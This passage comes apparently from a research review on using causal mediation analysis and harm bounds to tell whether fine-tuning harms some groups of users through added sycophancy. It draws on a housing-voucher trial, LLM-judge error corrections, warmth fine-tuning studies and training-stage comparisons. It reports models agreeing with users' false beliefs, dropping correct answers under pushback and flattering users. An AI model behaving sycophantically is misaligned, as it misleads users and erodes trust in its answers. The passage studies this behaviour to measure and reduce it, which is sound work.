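But all four intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no harm through school and neighbourhood, and with no benefit overall. The standard error of the indirect effect is about 7.4 points, so a trial would need about 48,000 boys, 23 times as many, for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.3 points. The interval for the total effect of −6.8 is probably misprinted, because it isn't centred on the estimate and its upper end is the same as that of the interval beside it. A symmetrical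 interval with the same lower end would reach about +15 and still include zero. The gain from withholding vouchers is calculated, because nobody ran a trial that withheld them from flagged boys. The analysis shows that the method can run on real data with a post-treatment confounder, but not that it can identify the people who are harmed.

The more readable version of the search, which uses the adaptive lasso, cleared boys whose parent had finished high school and who were not white, Black or Hispanic. If a boy had to meet both conditions to be cleared, the search flagged nearly everyone and so hardly identified a group, since few families in the trial were neither Black nor Hispanic.

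Rudolph and Díaz also doubt one of their assumptions, because changes in parents' jobs or income after the lottery could affect both a boy's surroundings and his drinking, and the analysis doesn't adjust for them. It is also unclear what the mediator represents. By most measures, the boys' schools and neighbourhoods improved with a voucher, so it is odd that this path should do harm. Rudolph and Díaz suggest that the measures stand in for something unrecorded, such as discrimination, suspensions and expulsions at schools with better results. A sycophancy score could mislead a developer in the same way. If the score rises along with another fault that causes the harm, training the model to score lower may not help anyone.

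### A different outcome can reverse the sign

The alcohol figures appear only in the preprint. In the journal version, Rudolph and Díaz looked instead for boys whose risk of psychiatric disorder rose through their school and neighbourhood. They also softened their advice. In the preprint, they called a likely harmful indirect effect a possible reason to caution against treatment, but in the journal version they say it would motivate further discussion of whether to treat.

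Krasnova, Duncan and colleagues (2026) published newer estimates for psychiatric disorders in *Indirect effect, through aspects of neighborhood affluence and racial/ethnic composition*. They studied about 3,300 Black and Hispanic adolescents from the same four cities. Their mediator combined the time a family spent in low-poverty areas with the neighbourhood's shares of graduates, Black residents and Hispanic residents. The effects are again in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more disorder.

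| | Total effect | Effect through the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Boys, mood disorders | +1 (−2 to +4) | +2 (0 to +3) |
| Boys, externalizing disorders (such as conduct disorder) | +2 (−2 to +6) | −3 (−9 to +3) |
| Girls, mood disorders | −4 (−8 to 0) | −1 (−4 to +2) |

For boys, the same change of neighbourhood appears to raise the risk of mood disorders and lower the risk of externalizing disorders, although the second estimate is very uncertain. Whether boys were harmed through the neighbourhood therefore depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. Sycophancy could likewise leave a group with more wrong answers but a better opinion of the service.

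A post-treatment confounder normally prevents researchers from estimating natural effects, but Krasnova and colleagues could estimate them by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the offer never makes a family less likely to move with a voucher. This is almost certain, since nobody can move with a voucher they don't have. The equivalent assumption for fine-tuning is that the new model retains all of the old model's knowledge. In the earlier example where each model has learned half of the answers, this would rule out the case in which fine-tuning replaced one half with the other, and the indirect effect would be −9 points. However, further training can erase knowledge, so a developer would have to test this assumption.

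### From harmed groups to harmed individuals

These results are all averages, so they don't determine the fraction negatively affected, which is the share of people whom the treatment makes worse off. Ignoring sampling error, the boys' PTSD rates of 1.9% and 6.2% are consistent with vouchers having caused PTSD in 4.3% of boys and prevented it in none. They are also consistent with vouchers having caused it in 6.2% and prevented it in the 1.9% who would otherwise have had it.

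Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, extend this fraction to separate paths. With higher outcomes being better, they define

direct: P{Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0))}

indirect: P{Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0))}

total: P{Y(1, M(1)) < Y(0, M(0))}

The direct fraction is the share of users who would do worse with the new model even if it were no more sycophantic towards them than the old one. The indirect fraction is the share who do worse with the new model because its sycophancy towards them changes from the old model's level to its own.

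Unlike average effects, the direct and indirect fractions don't add up to the total. Yan and colleagues give an example with two equal groups. In the first, the outcome goes from 1 to 0 when the treatment changes and back to 1 when the mediator changes. In the second, it goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Nobody ends up worse off, so the total fraction is zero, but the direct and indirect fractions are each 50%.

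The direct and indirect fractions, like the total fraction, depend on comparing two outcomes for the same person, so no randomised trial with one outcome per person can identify them. Dividing people into finer groups doesn't solve this, because two people with identical records may still respond differently. Both fractions also involve Y(1, M(0)), and identifying even its average requires assuming sequential ignorability.

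### Bounds for a yes-or-no outcome

The limits that Kallus derives for total harm apply to each path too, and for a yes-or-no outcome they take only a few lines to prove. Let V be a user's outcome before a step and U the outcome after it, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Users are harmed if V = 1 and U = 0, and helped if V = 0 and U = 1. Everyone else stays the same, so

P(V = 1) − P(U = 1) = share harmed − share helped

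The share helped can't be negative, so the share harmed is at least the fall in right answers. Everyone harmed was right before and is wrong afterwards, so the share harmed can't exceed either of those two shares. This gives

max{0, P(V = 1) − P(U = 1)} ≤ share harmed ≤ min{P(V = 1), P(U = 0)}

In group B, the users who state a false belief, the indirect effect through increased sycophancy lowers the share who end up right from 62% to 50%. Between 12% and 50% of the group are therefore harmed through sycophancy. The table shows one population in which 12% are harmed this way and another in which 50% are.

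| Share of group B | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Right at both levels of sycophancy | 50% | 12% |
| Right at the old level only (harmed) | 12% | 50% |
| Right at the new level only (helped) | 0% | 38% |
| Wrong at both levels | 38% | 0% |

In both columns, 62% are right at the old level and 50% at the new one. The range is much wider than for PTSD because the outcome is split almost evenly. When nearly everyone has the same outcome, fewer gains and losses can cancel out.

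The same calculation gives bounds for every path in the worked example:

| Share harmed | Group A | Group B | All users, from the two groups | All users, from pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0–24% | 0–38% | 0–26.8% | 0–26.8% |
| Indirect | 0.4–24.4% | 12–50% | 2.7–29.5% | 2.7–29.5% |
| Total | 0–24.4% | 4–50% | 0.8–29.5% | 0–29.5% |

Splitting the users into groups A and B raises only the lower limit for total harm, because group A's gain offsets group B's loss in the pooled data. The lower limit for indirect harm stays the same because sycophancy lowers the average in both groups, so there is no gain to offset a loss.

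Kallus therefore calculates the bounds from all recorded features instead of a few groups. If machine learning predicts the effects badly, the estimated bounds are wider than necessary but still hold. Kallus also bounds the harm that remains when each group gets whichever treatment is better for it on average. In the example, group B would stay on the old model. Up to 19.5% of all users could still be worse off than before the update, all of them in group A.

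For outcomes with many values, such as a score, Yan and colleagues use Makarov bounds, which apply similar reasoning at every threshold. If 20% of people would score 5 or less before the change and 30% after it, at least 10% must have dropped from above 5. The lower limit is the largest such gap at any threshold. The main formula for the upper limit assumes that nobody's outcome stays exactly the same, so its result can be too high for a yes-or-no outcome. For indirect harm in group B, it would give 100% instead of 50%. Yan and colleagues mention the correction in a footnote.

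### Narrowing the range for sycophancy

A developer can often narrow the limits on the share harmed by using the mediator. Sycophancy can harm a user only if the two models would give that user different kinds of reply, so the share harmed through sycophancy can't exceed the share whose kind of reply changed. If fine-tuning never made a reply less sycophantic, the kind of reply changed for 2% of group A and 40% of group B. The share harmed through sycophancy is then between 0.4% and 2% in group A and between 12% and 40% in group B. Over all users, the upper limit drops from 29.5% to 9.6%.

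A developer can estimate the share of changed replies by running users' messages through both models, but chance variation between runs will inflate the estimate. If all of group A's messages were alike and the runs were independent, the kind of reply would differ in about 20% of cases instead of 2%. Using the same random numbers for both models reduces this inflation.

The choice of upper limit can decide whether a model is released. Yan and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the largest average benefit among those whose bound on indirect harm is below some cap. If the cap were 10% of users, the new model would fail with an upper limit of 29.5% and pass with one of 9.6%.

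### A simulation and the adults in the housing trial

Yan and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data, where the true share of people harmed is known. They ran 300 simulations of 5,000 people each. The table gives the results with three recorded features. Its bounds are the tightest that unlimited data would allow.

| Path | Average effect | Share harmed | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +1.154 | 41.0% | 22.0–45.0% |
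| Indirect | +0.067 | 22.3% | 17.7–79.7% |
| Total | +1.220 | 22.0% | 8.2–33.3% |

The average indirect effect is slightly positive, yet the mediator harms more than a fifth of people. Yan and colleagues built the simulation so that each path helps some people and harms others, so it shows that this pattern can occur but doesn't show how common it is. In the simulation, the treatment never switches the mediator off, and it switches it on for at most 46% of people. An analyst who knew this could have lowered the upper limit from 79.7% to 46%.

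They then returned to Moving to Opportunity, this time studying the adults, whose mental health improved on average with a voucher. The mediator was neighbourhood poverty, and the outcome was a psychological distress score, reversed so that higher scores mean less distress. The wider ranges allow for sampling error.

| Path | Estimated bounds on the share harmed | Allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
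| Direct | 31.9–45.9% | 27.4–54.2% |
| Indirect | 4.2–93.5% | 0–96.9% |
| Total | 33.7–48.2% | 31.0–51.7% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that vouchers harmed at least 27% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. Neighbourhood poverty was the only mediator measured, so harm through any other channel, such as leaving friends behind, would count as direct. The range for indirect harm, which occurs through neighbourhood poverty, is too wide to be of much use.

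The bounds on total harm don't depend on any assumption about the mediator, but they are surprisingly high. Families used only about 54% of the vouchers. If an unused voucher neither helped nor harmed anyone, a lower limit of 33.7% means that at least about 62% of the adults who used a voucher to move had worse mental health than they would have had otherwise. This could be true even though the average improved, because the fraction includes any decline, however slight, and a smaller number of large gains can outweigh many small losses.

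The 27% for direct harm is best treated as provisional, because the choice of estimator matters much more on the housing data than it did in the simulations. A simpler estimator, which puts the predictions straight into the formula for the bounds, gives a lower limit for total harm of 13.3%, which differs from the first estimator's by 20 points. In the simulations, the two lower limits differed by about 4 points at most. The simpler estimator was less accurate there, but a gap this large suggests that the housing data are harder to model.

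## Measuring sycophancy separately from the outcome

In the housing trial, the mediator was a neighbourhood and the outcome was a teenager's drinking or mental health, so the two couldn't overlap. Sycophancy and wrong answers are harder to separate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement if it repeats the user's false claim. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model that changes a correct answer to match the user's opinion. These definitions suit the papers' purpose of finding where in a model the behaviour arises. But in a mediation analysis whose outcome is whether the reply is correct, they make a sycophantic reply wrong by definition.

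Suppose a developer analyses group B, the users who state a false belief, in this way. Sycophancy rises from 20% to 60%, and 90% of the new model's non-sycophantic replies are correct. The indirect effect is then 0.40 × (0 − 90), or −36 points. The calculation separates errors that echo the user from other errors, but its result would be negative in any group where sycophancy rose, so it isn't evidence that sycophancy harms anyone. Some of the errors it attributes to sycophancy may also come from the model's lack of knowledge.

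Both studies deal with this last problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly when the user states no opinion. A developer comparing two models should use the same questions for both, such as those that both models get right, because choosing questions separately for each model would mean comparing them on different questions.

### Ways to separate them

One solution is to measure the outcome in the user, as the worked example does. There, 38% of group B still end up right after a sycophantic reply from the new model, perhaps because they check it. Sycophancy could turn out to be harmless by this measure, so a finding of harm is informative. However, the developer needs participants or records of what users did afterwards.

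Another approach is to score the manner of a reply separately from its correctness. A model can flatter a user and still correct them, so Vennemeyer and colleagues record praise whether or not the answer is right. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a benchmark that scores five behaviours in replies to requests for personal advice. Two concern wording (emotional validation and indirect language), and three concern substance (moral endorsement, suggesting only coping measures, and accepting the user's framing). A developer who uses a wording score as the mediator learns how warm or hedged language affects users, but not how agreeing with a false claim affects them.

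A developer can also test for sycophancy without deciding who is right in a conflict. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave models the same personal conflict twice, told from opposite sides. They counted a model as sycophantic if it told both people they were not at fault.

Finally, the developer can measure sycophancy and the outcome at different turns. If a programmer misdiagnoses a bug, the mediator could be whether the model's first reply accepts the diagnosis, and the outcome whether the program works an hour later. The sycophancy measure should use the type of pressure that users apply. In three open models, Chen and colleagues found that one set of internal components carries a user's stated opinion into the answer, while another makes the model drop a correct answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?" The developer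 may therefore learn little about group B from a score based on asking "Are you sure?"

### When agreement is right

A score that counts all agreement as sycophancy would penalise a model for accepting a valid correction. Yang and colleagues therefore count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one when they test how models respond to pushback. If fine-tuning made a model better at accepting valid corrections, the cruder score would rise, and sycophancy would appear to help users.

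Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that takes the validity of the user's claim into account. It uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies, and works in two steps:

1. Label each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable.
2. Classify the reply to that claim as a strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation or explicit validation.

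Fixed rules then combine the two labels to decide whether the agreement was inappropriate. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate fault. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply describes the science as complex and still debated. This reply counts as implicit validation even though it never says the user is right.

The grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 replies (91.97%). It flagged every reply that the majority considered inappropriate, but it also flagged 24 (14%) of the others. All three annotators co-wrote the study and had discussed their disagreements before settling on their labels. On 99 further examples that were not in its instructions, the grader matched the agreed judgment of five experts 92.9% of the time.

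This grader uses the truth of the claim to define sycophancy, so it does not solve the problem of overlap. It works best with an outcome measured in the user. Alternatively, a developer could use the seven response types as a scale of agreement and treat the claim's validity as one of the features X, since it is fixed before either model replies.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also released SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages written for synthetic users. The messages vary in subject, stakes, the tactic used to press for agreement and how open the user seems to disagreement. These features are fixed before treatment, so they can define groups. Openness looks promising because, across 14 models, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% for the least open users and 14.0% for the most open. The tactic labels are less reliable. Two other LLM judges both detected the intended tactic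 in 75.7% of a sample of messages, but agreed that it was the main one in only 23.3%. SycoDrift also contains no claims labelled valid, so it can't be used to test whether a new model has become better at accepting correct ones.

### Several behaviours under one name

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise share a single mechanism. They represented each behaviour as a direction, calculated as the difference between a model's average internal activations with and without that behaviour. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the model's early layers but nearly unrelated by layer 25, and the direction for praise was distinct throughout. Adding or subtracting one direction changed the corresponding behaviour and left the others almost unchanged. Training that reduces praise may therefore leave agreement with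 false claims unchanged.

Benchmarks can also disagree about which models are sycophantic. Of the eight models that Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to pushback on factual answers, had ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic. Two developers using different benchmarks could reach opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model more sycophantic, so it is safer to treat the behaviours they measure as separate mediators.

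The same test can give different results depending on how the tester accesses the model. Klem and Peters compared the programming interface that researchers normally use with the public chat website. DeepSeek sided with both parties to a conflict in 82.3% of cases through the programming interface but 43% on the website. On most other measures, though, models were more sycophantic on the websites. A developer studying harm to users should therefore test the version those users see.

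None of these scores measures whether people find a reply sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five common ways of measuring sycophancy and finds that none of the reviewed studies measured human perception of it.

### What errors by the judge do

Suppose an LLM judge labels group B's replies and randomly mislabels sycophantic and other replies at the same rate, regardless of the model or the outcome.

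| Group B | No errors | 10% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled sycophantic, old → new model | 20% → 60% | 26% → 58% | 32% → 56% |
| Right answers after a reply labelled non-sycophantic, new model | 68% | 63.7% | 59.8% |
| Right answers after a reply labelled sycophantic, new model | 38% | 40.1% | 42.3% |
| Indirect effect (points) | −12 | −7.6 | −4.2 |
| Direct effect (points) | +8 | +3.6 | +0.2 |
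| Total effect (points) | −4 | −4 | −4 |

If the judge mislabels 10% of replies, the measured indirect effect is more than a third smaller than the true one. The errors shrink both the measured rise in sycophancy, from 40 points to 32, and the measured damage from a sycophantic reply, from 30 points to about 24. The total effect doesn't depend on the labels, so the loss missing from the indirect effect is counted in the direct effect. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) reports that the indirect effect is usually underestimated and the direct effect overestimated. In group B the indirect effect is a loss and the direct effect is a gain, so the direct gain looks smaller instead. With 20% of labels wrong, the developer would conclude that fine-tuning had barely helped group B and that removing the added sycophancy would recover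 only about 4 points.

If the judge's errors differ between groups, they can make a group look harmed through sycophancy when it isn't. Suppose 20% of both models' replies are sycophantic in every group, so the indirect effect is zero everywhere. The new model has learned to open with sympathy when users mention their feelings. The judge flags every sycophantic reply. It also wrongly flags 5% of non-sycophantic replies, but this rate rises to 30% for the new model's replies to users who mention their feelings. In that group, the share of replies flagged rises from 24% to 44% with the new model. If the new model's success rates are the same as in group B, the developer will find an indirect effect of −2.7 points for these users and zero for everyone else.

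Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. If p is the true rate of a behaviour, the error in its measured rate is

b = (false-positive rate) × (1 − p) − (miss rate) × p

A comparison is wrong by the difference between the two values of b, here 0.24 − 0.04, or 20 points. If the judge's error rates differ between groups but not between models, the judge can't create a change where none occurred, but it can make equal changes look unequal. For example, if sycophancy rose by 40 points in two groups, a judge that made no errors in one group and mislabelled 20% of both sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses in the other would report rises of 40 and 24 points.

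Such differences are plausible. Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, using six kinds of prompt, and checked how well an automatic scorer detected unsupported claims. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the kind of prompt, although the samples were small enough for chance to explain the variation. On matched cases, a user's confident tone raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to a more careful language-model rater.

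Grading errors can also depend on which model wrote the reply. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of sycophancy in relationship advice, Gemini 3 Flash graded GPT-5 Mini's replies more accurately than its own. Labelling errors can also create a false difference between groups. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), labels from ChatGPT suggested that people had lower educational ambitions for their children when the eldest was a boy, but expert labels gave no evidence of this.

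### Corrections that use human labels

If people label a sample of the replies, a developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of sycophantic replies it catches) and specificity (the share of other replies it clears). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

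In the example with 10% errors, the judge flags 58% of the new model's replies to group B, so the true rate is (0.58 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 60%. Calculating the indirect effect also requires the success rate after each kind of reply, which the developer can get by applying the correction separately to users who ended up right and those who ended up wrong. Among the 50% who ended up right, the judge flags 46.5% of replies, which the formula corrects to 45.6%. The success rate after a sycophantic reply is then 0.50 × 0.456 / 0.60, or 38%, which is the correct value. This method works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both sets of users.

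*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a developer can reuse these estimates for a new model as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the example with sympathetic replies, they change, so people need to label replies from both models in every group.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) proposes a method that makes no assumption about the judge's errors. Experts label a random sample in which every item has a known chance π of selection. For those items, the analyst replaces the judge's label with

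judge's label + (expert's label − judge's label) / π

If experts check one reply in ten, each error they find in the judge's labels counts ten times, to account for errors in the replies they didn't check. The average of the corrected labels is then unbiased, whatever errors the judge makes. The share of users who got a sycophantic reply and ended up right is also an average, so the same correction applies to it.

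The sample has to be random within each group. When Crayton deliberately chose difficult replies, only 63% of the scorer's positive labels for one kind of prompt were correct, compared with 97% in a balanced sample.

Small groups can require a considerable amount of expert labelling for their size. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that expert labels for 5–10% of the data are typically enough. But 5% of 1,000 conversations is only 50, and when Crayton used 48 labelled replies per kind of prompt, the corrected difference between two prompts had a 95% interval from −15 to +20 points. In one example from Lee and colleagues, estimating a single rate to within 5 points either way took about 200 labelled replies. Estimating a rate for each of two models in each of two groups would take about 800.

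Adding more LLM judges is a poor substitute, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Human labels contain errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that these distort estimates of the judge's accuracy.

### When the outcome is approval

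Many services record whether users liked a reply, such as through the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in training GPT-4o. Approval is easy to measure and clearly distinct from agreement with a false claim, but using it as the outcome can reverse the result. Suppose 80% of group B like a sycophantic reply and 60% like any other. Raising sycophancy from 20% to 60% then indirectly raises approval by 8 points, while the same change lowers the group's rate of right answers by 12 points. A search for harm through sycophancy would miss the harm to group B and might instead flag a group for which the new model had become less sycophantic.

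Cheng, Lee and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their experiments between which replies people liked and how those replies affected them. Approval may still matter to a developer because people stop using a service they dislike, but it can't replace measuring what happens to users. A developer who records both can look for groups in which approval rises while right answers fall, as these groups are the least likely to complain.

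## Controlled comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Once a developer can measure sycophancy and the outcome separately, they can run a paired evaluation, in which the old and new models answer the same prompts. Suppose a programmer asks for help with a bug and states a wrong diagnosis. The reply is sycophantic if it accepts the diagnosis, and the outcome is good if the code in the reply works. The developer samples 100 replies from each model. The old model accepts the diagnosis 20 times and writes working code 54 times. The new one accepts it 60 times and writes working code 50 times. Apart from sampling error, the total effect of fine-tuning on this prompt is a 4-point drop in working code, and sycophancy rises by 40 points. Neither figure depends on assumptions about the mediator, sycophancy.

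Of the new model's 60 sycophantic replies, 23 contain working code, compared with 27 of the other 40. These counts alone don't show how much of the gap is due to sycophancy. The prompt is always the same, so its difficulty can't explain the gap. But in some runs the model may misread the program, which could lead it both to accept the diagnosis and to write bad code. The effect of sycophancy would then be smaller than the gap.

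Researchers who compare models before and after fine-tuning have mostly measured the total effect, the change in sycophancy, or both.

### The warmth study

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions from four tests. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

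The researchers also added sentences to the questions, some expressing a mood, a relationship with the model or the stakes, and others stating a false belief about the answer.

| Added to the question | Rise in errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Deference or admiration | 5.24 |
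| A false belief, with or without the other additions | 11 |

Accuracy fell in every row, so this is not an example of fine-tuning that helps on average but harms a group. The study does show that the harm was uneven and that standard tests can miss it. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a mathematics test, except that Llama-8b, the smallest model, lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

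A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives each model's scores. Qwen-32b's MMLU score rose from 81.7% to 82.9%, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen a slight improvement. But the model's accuracy fell by 27.5 points when a sad user stated a false belief.

| Rise in errors (points) | Question alone | Sadness | False belief | Both |
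|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness made the loss larger in three models and smaller in the other two. The average of 11.9 points is therefore a poor guide to which users a particular model will harm, and developers have to estimate the effects for their own models. The researchers also assigned the added sentences to questions at random, so the results show the effect of the words. The loss among people who are actually sad may be different, because they may ask different questions.

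The 11-point rise in errors with a stated false belief includes errors unrelated to the belief. Averaged over all contexts, the preprint's regression gives a rise of 11.0 points with a stated belief and 7.6 without one, so the belief adds 3.4 points. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this difference as the increase in sycophancy, because questions that a model gets wrong either way cancel out.

This measure of sycophancy consists of errors, so it can't also be the mediator in an analysis of errors. The 3.4 points would equal the indirect effect through sycophancy only if the other damage from warmth training were the same with and without a stated belief. They are also a net figure. In one of the preprint's two wordings, the user rejects the right answer by name, which could help a model that would otherwise have missed it, and such gains would offset some of the errors from sycophancy.

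The preprint contains one case of an average gain with harmed groups, though it comes from an instruction and not from fine-tuning. When the researchers told Llama-70b to be warm, its accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and by an average of 1.0 point over all 18 combinations of context and belief. It fell in only three combinations, in which the user had a false belief and was sad (−3.7), angry (−3.5) or facing high stakes (−1.2). The preprint gives no margins of error for these figures, so the result needs a second test on new questions. The same instruction made Qwen-32b less accurate in all 18 combinations.

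### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training data. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations as the warm models, but with the replies rewritten to sound cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth probably causes the damage.

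*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this. Using controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the loss after this kind of fine-tuning to distribution shift, a difference between the fine-tuning conversations and the data the model learned from earlier. It still finds a trade-off in some settings, such as when reinforcement learning aimed at empathy made models more empathetic but worse at recalling facts.

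The two sets of results are compatible if cold rewriting itself improves accuracy. Suppose training on these conversations lowers accuracy by 5 points, warm wording lowers it by another 2, and cold wording raises it by 5. The warm model would lose 7 points and the cold model none, even though warmth caused only 2 points of the loss. Cold training did raise Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions by 7.1 points, so it isn't a neutral comparison. Training a model on the same conversations with their original replies would separate the effect of warm wording from the effect of training on the conversations.

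*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) calls for placebo controls of this kind whenever researchers explain why a model's behaviour changed. It also says these explanations should use paired prompts and make predictions that researchers can test by intervening on the model.

Reply length could also have explained the warm models' extra errors. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer replies contained slightly fewer errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues added length to their regression, the effect of warmth training fell from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

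Adjusting for reply length is a small mediation analysis, because fine-tuning changes the length of replies. The regression links each extra 100 characters to 0.32 points fewer errors. The warm replies were 143 characters shorter, which accounts for about 0.46 points, close to the 0.44 that the adjustment removed. The estimated total effect is therefore 7.43 points, and the estimated direct effect, which excludes the effect through length, is 6.99 points.

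Question difficulty could confound the 6.99 figure, because the regression controlled for the test and the model but not for the individual question. If models write more on hard questions, long replies will look less helpful than they are. If 100 extra characters really reduced errors by 2 points, the shorter replies would account for about 2.9 of the 7.43 points.

Adjusting for length can also make the comparison less fair. If the warm model writes less on every question, an 800-character reply from it will tend to answer a harder question than an 800-character reply from the original. The total effect is the better measure of how much worse off users are, since they get the shorter replies too.

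Leaving out refusals causes a similar problem. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded them from three of the four tests, but fine-tuning changed how often models refused. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70b refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50. This could raise the warm model's error rate on the medical test by up to 4 points if it got all the extra questions it answered wrong. Refusals can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o's barely changed. A developer could avoid the problem by counting refusals as a separate outcome.

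### Which stage of training adds sycophancy

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, because raters and the reward models trained on their choices often favour sycophantic replies. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring sycophancy after every stage of training in three open models. They used SycEval, which measures how often a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one after pushback; the Perez test, which measures how often a model sides with the user's opinion, with 50% as neutral; and ELEPHANT.

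| Sycophancy (%) | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
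| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every score was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the Perez test. It came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

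Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. On average, examples from supervised fine-tuning scored about the same as those from preference training, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues treat these scores as suggestive, because a high score doesn't prove that a dataset made the model more sycophantic.

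Preference training may still contribute. In all three models' preference data, the replies that raters or judges chose scored higher on average than those they rejected. Other AI systems also wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data. Those systems had already gone through preference training and could have passed on sycophancy they learned from it.

The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes research that separates deferring to an answer in the prompt from abandoning a correct answer when challenged without an argument. Abandoning correct answers in this way was largely absent from the base models and appeared only after later training. The base models in Yang and colleagues' study often gave way, but that study used SycEval, in which the pushback escalates from simple disagreement to arguments and citations.

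*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) warns that testing base and final models in a chat format can make later training seem to create a tendency the base model already had. It cites experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which base models yielded to simulated peer pressure at least as much as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

To measure the effect of one round of fine-tuning, a developer should therefore compare the new model with the version just before it, in the same format. Comparing it with the base model would mix in the effects of every stage between them. The developer should also break the results down by topic. For example, preference training raised Tülu 3's Perez score by 7.2 points, mainly because of questions about philosophy. Yang and colleagues measured how training changed the mediator, sycophancy, but not how that change affected users.

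### Rewards for agreement

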